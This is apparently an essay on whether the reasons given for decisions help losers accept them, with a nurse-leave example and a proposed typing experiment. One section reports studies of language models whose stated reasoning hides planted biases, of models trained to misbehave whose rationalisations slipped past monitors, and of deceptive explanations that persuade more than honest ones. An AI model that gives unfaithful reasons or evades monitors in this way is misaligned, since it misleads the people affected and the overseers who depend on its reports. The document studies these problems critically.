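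Popular accounts often leave out the large favour, and even the result for small favours is uncertain, since it rests on about 15 people per wording. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that across both kinds of favour the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, did not get the same result in similar experiments at copying machines. People were more willing to give way to someone who felt sick than to someone who didn't want to wait, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

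Having Christmas Day off is a large favour, so Beth will probably notice that the ward's reason is empty. The German participants who viewed refusals more favourably when they came with an empty reason were reading about strangers and had nothing to lose. Empty reasons may do more harm in the minor decisions that a scheduling system makes by the hundred, such as who works an ordinary Tuesday evening.

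Asking people whether they liked an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it was empty. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age to start drawing a state pension. After each practice case, one group read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life ahead should wait for higher monthly payments. Another read only that the recommended age would bring in the most money, and a third read nothing. When they later chose without help, the group given useful explanations was wrong by 2.5 years on average. The group given empty ones was wrong by 3.1 years, no better than the group given none. Yet both groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI.

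An empty reason may satisfy people less when they know a machine made the decision. Shymanski and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which empty reasons increased trust or reduced suspicions of bias, but only when a human seemed to be responsible. In the case of the German letters, however, an empty reason helped nearly as much when the machine decided as when the official did.

Even an explanation with some content can work mainly as reassurance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 ward managers and four nurses to accept or decline an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person judged six suggestions that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that didn't. Most of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful, and several said they were more willing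 to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without.

The participants wore eye-tracking glasses. When the screen showed reasons, the typical share of time they spent looking at the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that people treated the reason as a "reassurance cue" and checked less themselves. That is plausible, but the reasons also added text to the screen, and reading it would have reduced the plan's share anyway. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance. The participants were also judging advice, and none of them had lost a day off. Rollwagen and colleagues do consider the people who lose by a schedule, warning that explanations could make it look fairer to nurses than it is.

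### Reasons that the system did not use

Suppose the ward tells Beth that parents of young children come first, but the system picked Dora because she wrote the longest request. Lazar would call the ward's reason a mere justification. Beth might spend weeks arguing about whether parents should come first, when she lost the day because her message was short.

Language models are prone to giving such accounts. Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted a bias in a model's input, and the model's written reasoning justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias. They also cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues of models trained to misbehave in one narrow way. Some of their reasoning contained open plans to deceive, but some contained only harmless-sounding rationalisations that monitors missed. Many companies now hide their models' full reasoning and show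 users a summary, and Panfilov and colleagues found in 2026 that these summaries can misrepresent the reasoning.

Henselmans and colleagues tested models on 200 moral dilemmas and found that appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the main arguments in the models' reasoning but 16% in their later justifications. The researchers suspect that consequences are easier to defend in a short text. A person who loses by a decision and reads only the justification may therefore think the model compared costs and benefits when it had mostly weighed values or followed a rule.

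Readers can't be expected to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study in which people who saw one answer at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

It is safest to put the rule in ordinary software and use the language model only to word the letter, which anyone can then compare with the rule. If a language model makes the decision, the ward should treat its stated reason as a claim to test. Suppose the ward's rule puts parents of young children first, then people who worked last Christmas, then those with the longest service. Beth would win under this rule if she had young children, so the ward can change that one fact and run the system again several times. If Dora keeps winning, the reason in Beth's letter was false.

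### Persuasion and tailored reasons

A true reason can also mislead people if the writer chooses it only for its effect, and AI systems have become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts, including world championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

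These experiments suggest why an AI might be able to talk someone out of a grievance, though they don't show how well it could. The AI's advantage came largely from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. Beth can check two facts about her case but hardly forty, so a limit on the length of explanations would protect her as well as save her time. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also reports that deceptive systems that explained themselves convinced people more than honest systems did.

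Besides producing more arguments, an AI system can choose a different one for each person. Suppose it has read the nurses' messages and guessed that Amir respects long service, that Beth is fond of children and that Carl believes in taking turns. It drafts three letters:

- **To Amir:** Long service comes first, and Dora has been here longer than you.
- **To Beth:** Parents of young children come first, and Dora is one.
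- **To Carl:** People who worked last Christmas come first, and you did not.

Every fact about the nurses is correct, and each letter may well satisfy its reader. US senators got a similar benefit from adapting their explanations to constituents who disagreed with them. But if the ward pinned all three letters to the noticeboard, the nurses would see that each letter puts a different consideration first, and that only one can come first. Beth would also see that, by the standard in Amir's letter, she should have had the day.

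The letters could differ honestly if they all came from the ward's one rule. Beth would read that Dora has young children and she does not. Carl would read that he and Dora both have young children, but only Dora worked last Christmas. Amir would read that he and Dora are equal on both counts, but Dora has been there longer. These letters could hang side by side, with the rule above them. (If some of the facts were private, a staff representative could compare the letters instead.)

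Publishing the reasons together exposes contradictions, but it doesn't show whether somebody picked the rule to suit the result. The three priorities can go in six orders. Two of these give the day to Dora, three to Beth and one to Carl. A manager who wanted Dora to win could pick one of her two orders and write consistent letters, just as an official can choose a voting rule after seeing the votes. The ward therefore has to publish the order before anyone applies for leave. It also has to be careful about what it leaves out, because a selection of genuine material can mislead, as the selection of profiles in the MIT experiment did.

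### Consoling losers and exploiting them

Institutions could exploit people's trust in fair procedures long before AI. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed three decades of research and warned that people's wish for voice and dignity leaves them open to manipulation, because an authority can offer respectful treatment as an easy substitute for a fair result. In one case MacCoun reports, lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared she would refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her. The judge, in his robe, staged a hearing in an otherwise empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

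MacCoun compares such tactics to what the sociologist Erving Goffman, in a 1952 essay on con artists, called "cooling the mark out", which means helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley suggests that this can be easy. An experimenter set students a heavy workload, giving some no say and telling others that the decision was final but that they were welcome to comment on it. After listening to the comments, the experimenter calmly repeated the decision. The students invited to comment thought the procedure fairer than those given no say did. They even felt they had more control, although they knew nothing would change. An AI interviewer could offer everyone who loses such a hearing at almost no cost.

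But some people lose by decisions that were right, and they need a way to come to terms with losing. MacCoun points out that many psychologists consider adjusting to what one can't change a sign of mental health. Unlike Goffman's victim, who was robbed, Beth would only be unlucky if just one nurse could have Christmas Day off and Dora had the best claim, and she would gain nothing by staying angry.

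This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all consolation is suspect. It doesn't excuse the judge, who could have told the plaintiff that the hearing would not affect the settlement. The students' reactions suggest that honesty about this need not spoil the benefit. The reply also doesn't cover a method that consoles people equally well whether or not the institution has wronged them. MacCoun quotes the prayer that asks for serenity to accept what one cannot change, courage to change what one can, and wisdom to know the difference. An empty or tailored reason may bring Beth serenity, but it won't help her tell whether she should complain.

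### Accepting the right decisions

A good reason should make people more willing to accept sound decisions and less willing to accept flawed ones. A decision is flawed if, for example, it relies on a wrong fact, breaks the institution's own rule or follows a rule that nobody had the right to adopt. One can measure this discriminating acceptance as a difference:

discrimination = % of losers who accept sound decisions − % who accept flawed ones

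Suppose a hospital refuses 100 requests for leave from nurses, and ten of the refusals are flawed. If the hospital gives no reasons, the nurses accept half of the sound refusals and half of the flawed ones. A soothing letter raises acceptance to 70% for both. An informative letter also raises it to 70% for sound refusals, but lowers it to 20% for flawed ones.

| Letter | Accept a sound refusal (of 90) | Accept a flawed refusal (of 10) | Total |
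|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Soothing | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Informative | 63 | 2 | 65 |

A manager who looked only at the total would choose the soothing letter, even though its discrimination is zero and the informative letter's is 50 points. The informative letter leads to five more complaints, all from nurses who are right to complain.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closest to applying this standard, though it concerned exam questions. High-school graduates each saw an AI system's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Few participants could have solved the problems themselves, so most had to rely on whatever explanation they received. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

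| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the arguments for and against did. But the one-sided arguments and the full reasoning also led people to accept more wrong answers, while the two-sided arguments lowered that share by six points. With 25 people in each group, a change of that size could be chance. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell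 right answers from wrong ones.

Two-sided reasons for a loser would include the best case against the decision. Beth's letter could add that she has nine years' more service than Dora and would have won if service had come first. Meinard and Tsoukiàs give a theoretical argument for the same practice. They point out that if a justification only had to convince people, the most manipulative adviser would count as the most legitimate. They require a search for counterarguments, which is meant to bring out the inconvenient facts that misleading arguments leave out.

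### Cross-examining a model

Henselmans and colleagues proposed a way to automate part of this search in September 2026. Their test has four steps:

1. A model gives its verdict on a moral dilemma, along with its reasoning and a justification.
2. A second model identifies the type of argument and adapts the standard critical questions for that type to the case. If the argument appeals to a rule, for instance, one might ask whether this case should be an exception.
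3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict. People settle any disagreement about whether the defence failed.

The judges agreed on failure in about 90% of cases. Overall, 18% of the defences failed at least one criterion, from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models seldom contradicted themselves. More often, they hedged under questioning until too little of the original argument remained. The reasoning held up slightly better than the justification written for readers in all eight models where the researchers could compare them.

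A hospital could put its leave letters through such a test before sending them, and it would probably catch the empty ones, since "according to the leave criteria" gives the model nothing to defend. But a low score is ambiguous. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that backing down can be the right response when an affected person raises a good objection, and their dilemmas involved no such person. The test also measures how well a model can defend a reason, even if that reason played no part in the decision. A model that had picked Dora because her request was long might still defend giving parents priority well, and the ward would discover the real reason only by changing the facts and running the system again.

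## How to test whether reasons sustain acceptance

Researchers have given reasons to people with real losses, and have tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. No experiment seems to have done both. In such an experiment, some of the people who lose would have been wronged, and a good letter would let them find out. It would need only some typing, a modest amount of money and many participants.

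### The experiment

Four strangers sign up online for half an hour of typing, at £5 each. They work as two pairs and never meet. Each group of four also shares £20, with £8 going to each member of one pair and £2 to each member of the other. Participants know these amounts in advance. They also know that either a person or an AI system will use a fixed rule to choose which pair gets more, working from files that can contain wrong figures.

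The rule gives the larger share to the pair that typed more pages. The researchers assign the pages at random. Nina and her partner Omar get eight pages each, while the other two people get either six or ten each. Nina knows how many pages she and Omar typed, but not how many the others typed. She can end up in one of three situations.

| Situation | Pages her pair typed | Pages in her file | Pages the other pair typed | Result |
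|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 16 | 16 | 12 | £8 |
| Sound loss | 16 | 16 | 20 | £2 |
| Flawed loss | 16 | 8 | 12 | £2 instead of £8 |

The researchers plant a wrong figure in randomly chosen files before anyone decides. A person and an AI model then each apply the rule to every file. The researchers use only the groups on which the two agree, and toss a coin to settle whose decision counts. The person and the AI therefore decide the same cases the same way, and the researchers can truthfully name the decider in every letter.

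A study like this can use both real people and a real AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or no one. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they gave. People's opinions of a decider may likewise be a poor guide to what they do about its decisions.

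Nina receives one of four letters at random. Each tells her who decided and that the larger share went to the other pair.

| Reason | What the letter adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Empty | "This follows the allocation criteria." |
| Rule | "The larger share goes to the pair that typed more pages." |
| Claim weighed | The rule, plus: "Your file shows 16 pages for your pair and 20 for the other." |

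After a flawed loss, the last letter gives the figures as 8 and 12, and Nina can see at once that the 8 is wrong. The other letters don't help her find the mistake. Two deciders, four reasons and two kinds of loss make 16 versions of losing.

### Random losses without lies

If typing speed decided who won, the losers would be slower typists than the winners, and perhaps more tired or less confident. Any gap in acceptance could come from those differences. Assigning the pages at random prevents this. Everyone whose answers count has typed eight pages, so winners and losers have had the same experience until the letter arrives. The experiment also needs winners, which Fulay and colleagues' experiment lacked, because the gap is measured between winners and losers.

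The typing experiment can be run without lies, although it would be simpler to pick the winners at random and pretend that a rule had chosen them. Economists have a strong norm against lying to participants, partly because people who expect lies may not take the next experiment seriously. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics*, surveyed 788 researchers and found broad disagreement about practices that mislead without an outright lie. They also discuss the economist David Cooper's four conditions for allowing deception: it does no unusual harm, the study would be prohibitively difficult without it, participants learn the truth afterwards, and the study is valuable enough. Lying in the typing experiment would fail the second condition.

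*Experimental methods* argues for weighing the drawbacks and benefits of deception instead of banning it, especially online. But deception would be an unusually serious problem here because the researchers want to see who comes back weeks later. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) found that deceiving people affected which of them returned for another experiment.

The researchers still withhold one fact from participants, who know that files can contain wrong figures but not that the researchers put them there. Many economists, though not all, think this kind of omission is acceptable. The researchers should explain it at the end and pay every wronged loser the missing £6, whether or not she complained.

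Researchers have other honest ways to control who wins. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used financial problems with two equally good answers, so that an AI could sincerely agree with a participant or recommend the alternative. This works well for advice, but in a decision between two people with equal claims, the true reason for the result would be a coin toss, and a letter about the merits would be a mere justification in Lazar's sense.

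Bardsley (2001), in *Control Without Deception*, proposed showing each participant several scenarios, most of them fictitious, and telling them that any of the scenarios could be the real one. Nina could then react to four letters instead of one. The researchers would get more answers from each person, but each loss would probably hurt less because it would have only a one in four chance of being real.

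### Four measures

The first measure is stated acceptance, and using the seven-point Swedish question makes the results comparable with earlier work. Esaiasson and colleagues also asked pupils in their classroom experiments to place themselves between complying with the decision and working against it, which is closer to behaviour.

The second test is costly refusal, adapted from the ultimatum game. In the version in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), one person proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Here, Nina could cancel the winners' £8 shares by giving up some or all of her own £2. She would say whether she'd do so at each of four prices (25p, 50p, £1 and £2) before learning which one applied. A loser who pays £2 to overturn a decision clearly hasn't accepted it.

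Losers must give something up to refuse, because protest is otherwise hard to tell apart from self-interest. In the token experiment by Hansson and colleagues, losers kept whatever they took from the winners, so greedy and indignant losers could behave alike. Dickson, Gordon and Huber describe a similar difficulty in *Identifying legitimacy* (2022): whatever affects people's inner motivation to comply with an authority usually changes their other incentives too. In an earlier laboratory study, *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (2015), they let participants help or hinder an authority that could punish one member of their group, and treated that choice as a sign of how legitimate participants found the authority. Nina may also refuse out of envy, but the sums are the same for every loser, so envy can't explain a difference in refusals between letters.

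The third measure is complaints and appeals. Nina can complain in writing for free or pay 50p to appeal. If someone finds that a wrong figure changed the result, she gets back her 50p and receives the £6 she was owed. The researchers have to count appeals against sound and flawed decisions separately, since an appeal against a flawed decision is a success. Because an appeal might make refusal unnecessary, they should ask Nina about both appealing and refusing, then pick one of her answers at random to carry out.

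Finally, four weeks later, the researchers invite all the losers to a second round with the same kind of decider. Those who return can choose to have a coin toss decide instead. People who stay away count as having left, and the researchers must keep them in the analysis. Some will be on holiday, but holidays should be equally common whichever letter people received. A study of an online forum gives some reason to expect the wording to matter. Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again* (2025) reports that the way people learned of a rejection made a substantial difference for newcomers to the forum.

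Using several measures guards against mistaking approval for acceptance, which differed in the nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues. The researchers should still name one main measure before they start. Otherwise, comparing each of three kinds of reason with no reason on four measures would give them 12 chances to find an effect by luck.

### Two formulas

The first formula expresses the effect of a reason as a share of the gap between winners and losers:

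share of gap closed = (losers with the reason − losers without) / (winners without − losers without)

Suppose that without reasons, winners rate their acceptance at 5.5 and losers at 3.5. A reason raises the losers' rating to 3.9.

(3.9 − 3.5) / (5.5 − 3.5) = 0.4 / 2.0 = 20%

The winners' figure has to come from people who received no reason. Otherwise, a letter that made winners feel guilty would seem to close the gap without helping any losers. The formula should also use only losses from sound decisions, since nobody should want to reconcile Nina to a mistake. It is unreliable when the gap is small, because a chance difference of a tenth of a point can then look like a large share of it.

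The second formula measures whether reasons help losers to tell sound decisions from flawed ones:

gain in discrimination = (sound − flawed, with reasons) − (sound − flawed, without reasons)

| Average acceptance | Sound loss | Flawed loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim weighed | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| No reason | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

The gain in this invented example is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 points. Without a reason, Nina cannot know which kind of loss she had, so the difference of 0.1 must be due to chance. Subtracting it matters more outside the laboratory, where people with strong claims may be angrier from the start. If the researchers had ignored the difference between sound and flawed losses, they would have found average acceptance of 3.4 with the reason and 3.45 without, and concluded that the letter had no effect.

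### How many losers it takes

A small experiment could easily miss a gain of 0.4 points. If acceptance ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, the gain is 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2).

With *n* losers in each of two arms, the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to get there four times out of five. Solving for *n* gives:

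losers per arm = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggests rounding the 15.7 up to 16, which is easier to remember.

| Effect (d) | Losers per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.28 | 200 |
| 0.34 | 136 |

Hansson and colleagues designed their experiment to detect an effect of 0.34 and found one of 0.28. They had 214 losers, about 107 per arm, so another experiment of that size could well miss the effect.

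Lehr gives another version of the formula for yes-or-no outcomes such as appeals and returns. Each arm needs 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² people, where *p* is the average of the two proportions and *d* is the difference between them. Detecting a rise in appeals from 20% to 30% takes 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.1² = 300 losers per arm.

For each of the four reasons, the typing experiment needs 392 people who lose through a sound decision. That makes 1,568 people, split evenly between human and AI deciders. An equal number must lose through a flawed decision, which brings the total to 3,136. Another 392 must win and receive no reason. Counting the pairs they compete against, the experiment needs 7,056 participants in 1,764 groups. At £40 a group, plus £6 for each person who loses through a flawed decision, it would cost about £80,000, excluding the second round and the deciders' pay.

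A test needs fewer participants if its groups are made up of strangers. In one round of the Swedish classroom experiments, 483 pupils took part, but Esaiasson and colleagues could assign procedures only to whole classes, of which there were 21, averaging 23 pupils each. Classmates influence each other, so 23 of them provide less information than 23 strangers. If only 5% of the variation in answers lay between classes, the sample would have to be about twice as large as a sample of strangers (1 + 22 × 0.05 = 2.1).

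Testing whether a reason works better from one decider than from another takes far more people. This difference between two differences is an interaction, and its standard error is twice that of the average effect. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the total sample, which for the comparison of one reason with none means 3,136 losers instead of 784. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction half as large needs 16 times the sample. If researchers test for this smaller interaction in an experiment with 80% power for the average effect, they have a 10% chance of a significant result, and a significant estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

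In the German refusal letters, a causal reason raised fairness ratings by 1.02 points on average, and the gains for a machine and an official differed by only 0.40, so the difference between deciders may be even smaller than half the average gain. By the same reasoning, detecting that difference takes 26 times the sample needed to detect the average gain. The typing experiment can estimate how much the decider matters, but it is unlikely to give a firm answer.

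Discrimination, meaning how much more people accept sound decisions than flawed ones, is also an interaction, but a much easier one to detect if reasons work by informing people. A letter that raises acceptance of sound decisions and lowers it for flawed ones produces an interaction far larger than its average effect. With 392 losers in each of the four cells, the experiment could detect a gain in discrimination of about 0.57 points, well below the 0.9 in the example.

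### Information, respect or hardly anything

The next table shows what each view of how reasons work would lead one to expect, compared with giving no reason.

| Letter and loss | Information | Respect | Hardly at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason, sound loss | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Claim weighed, sound loss | Gain | Gain, not much larger than from the empty reason | No gain |
| Claim weighed, flawed loss | Fall | Gain, unless the wrong figure offends | No change |
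| Gain in discrimination | Large | None, unless the wrong figure offends | None |

The information view would be damaged most if a letter explaining how the claim was weighed raised acceptance equally whether the decision was sound or flawed. Losers in the flawed cases would have seen the wrong figure and been soothed by the letter anyway. The most damaging result for the respect view would be that an empty reason had no effect while the two letters with content did well. If an empty reason did help, that would be weaker evidence in favor of the respect view, because people may respond to it out of habit without feeling respected.

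If Nina is less willing to accept a flawed loss, it might be because she has learned that she should have won, or because having half her work overlooked is insulting. The researchers could separate these explanations with another version in which the file again shows 8 pages for her pair instead of 16, but the other pair typed 20. The mistake is just as careless, but she would have lost without it. If she objects to losing when she should have won, she should accept this loss almost as readily as a sound one, but if the carelessness offends her, her acceptance should fall here too.

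It would also help to ask recipients about the letter. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) asks people whether they received enough information to judge if the procedure was fair. That question and one about respect would show whether each letter had the intended effect on its readers. As with the Swedish fairness ratings, the answers would not prove that this effect led readers to accept the decision.

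To support the view that reasons hardly matter, researchers have to decide in advance which effects would be large enough to care about and then rule them out, which *Sample Size Justification* lists as one aim when planning a sample. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real effect. Suppose they choose 0.4 points, a fifth of the gap. If a reason truly has no effect, 392 losers per arm give a 95% interval that extends about 0.28 points on either side of the estimate, and an 80% chance that the whole interval lies below 0.4.

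The measures could also give conflicting results. If a reason raised stated acceptance by half a point but people refused, appealed and stayed away as often as before, it would have changed little beyond what they said.

### A field trial

Losing £6 is very different from losing a job or a nursery place, so the result would need testing on real decisions. Field experiments on rejection letters go back at least to *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters* (Gilliland, Groth and colleagues, 2001). *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) reports a larger experiment at a staffing company in India, in which the researchers randomly assigned text messages to more than 7,700 rejected applicants and recorded who applied again within two months.

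| Message | Women who reapplied | Men who reapplied |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 7.3% | 12.9% |
| Others were "better qualified" | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Others were "closer matches" | 10.8% | 12.0% |

The message made no significant difference to men. Women were more likely to reapply if they read that others were closer matches (p = 0.024). This result is encouraging but uncertain, because only about 480 women received each message, and by Lehr's rule a reliable test of the difference between reapplication rates of 7% and 11% needs about 820 per message. Reapplying also doesn't show that a woman accepted the rejection.

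The study also has an ethical weakness. It assigned reasons to applicants at random, so the company could tell a woman that others were closer matches when it had preferred their qualifications. *Staying in the game* (Cairo, 2025) describes a trial that avoids this problem because all the information it gives about rank is true. The trial involves about 930 rejected applicants to the Lundbeck Foundation, which funds research. All of them receive general statistics, and some, chosen at random, also learn how their application ranked or get personal feedback. The trial runs until the end of 2028 and tracks whether people apply again, what they publish and whether they are promoted. It can detect a change of 7 to 8 percentage points in the share who reapply.

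A city that allocates nursery places by computer could run a similar trial. Suppose it refuses 3,000 families a year. It sends all of them the usual letter, which gives the rule and the deadline for appeals. It also tells a randomly chosen half how many points the system gave them, what the points were for, and how many they would have needed. The city then compares how many families in each half appeal, complain, or apply again in the next round, and surveys both halves on whether they accept the decision.

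The researchers can't plant mistakes in such a trial, but they can look for existing ones. If auditors check every file and find that 5% of the refusals were wrong, each half of the trial contains about 75 wrong refusals. That is just enough, since detecting a rise in appeals against them from 10% to 30% requires 64 per half. The auditors have to correct every mistake, including those no parent noticed, as soon as the short window for appeals closes.

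The researchers also can't hand out nursery places at random to measure the gap between winners and losers, but where a city already breaks ties by lottery, they can compare families who won and lost the same draw.

The fuller letter should only add to what families would have received anyway. Giving one group no reason would be hard to defend, and if the city automates its decisions, it may conflict with the right to an explanation under European law. An ethics committee would have to agree to families being told about the trial only afterwards, since telling them beforehand that letters differ would prompt them to compare. Some parents will compare letters anyway, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. If the fuller letter quickly exposes many mistakes, the city should stop the trial and send that letter to every family.
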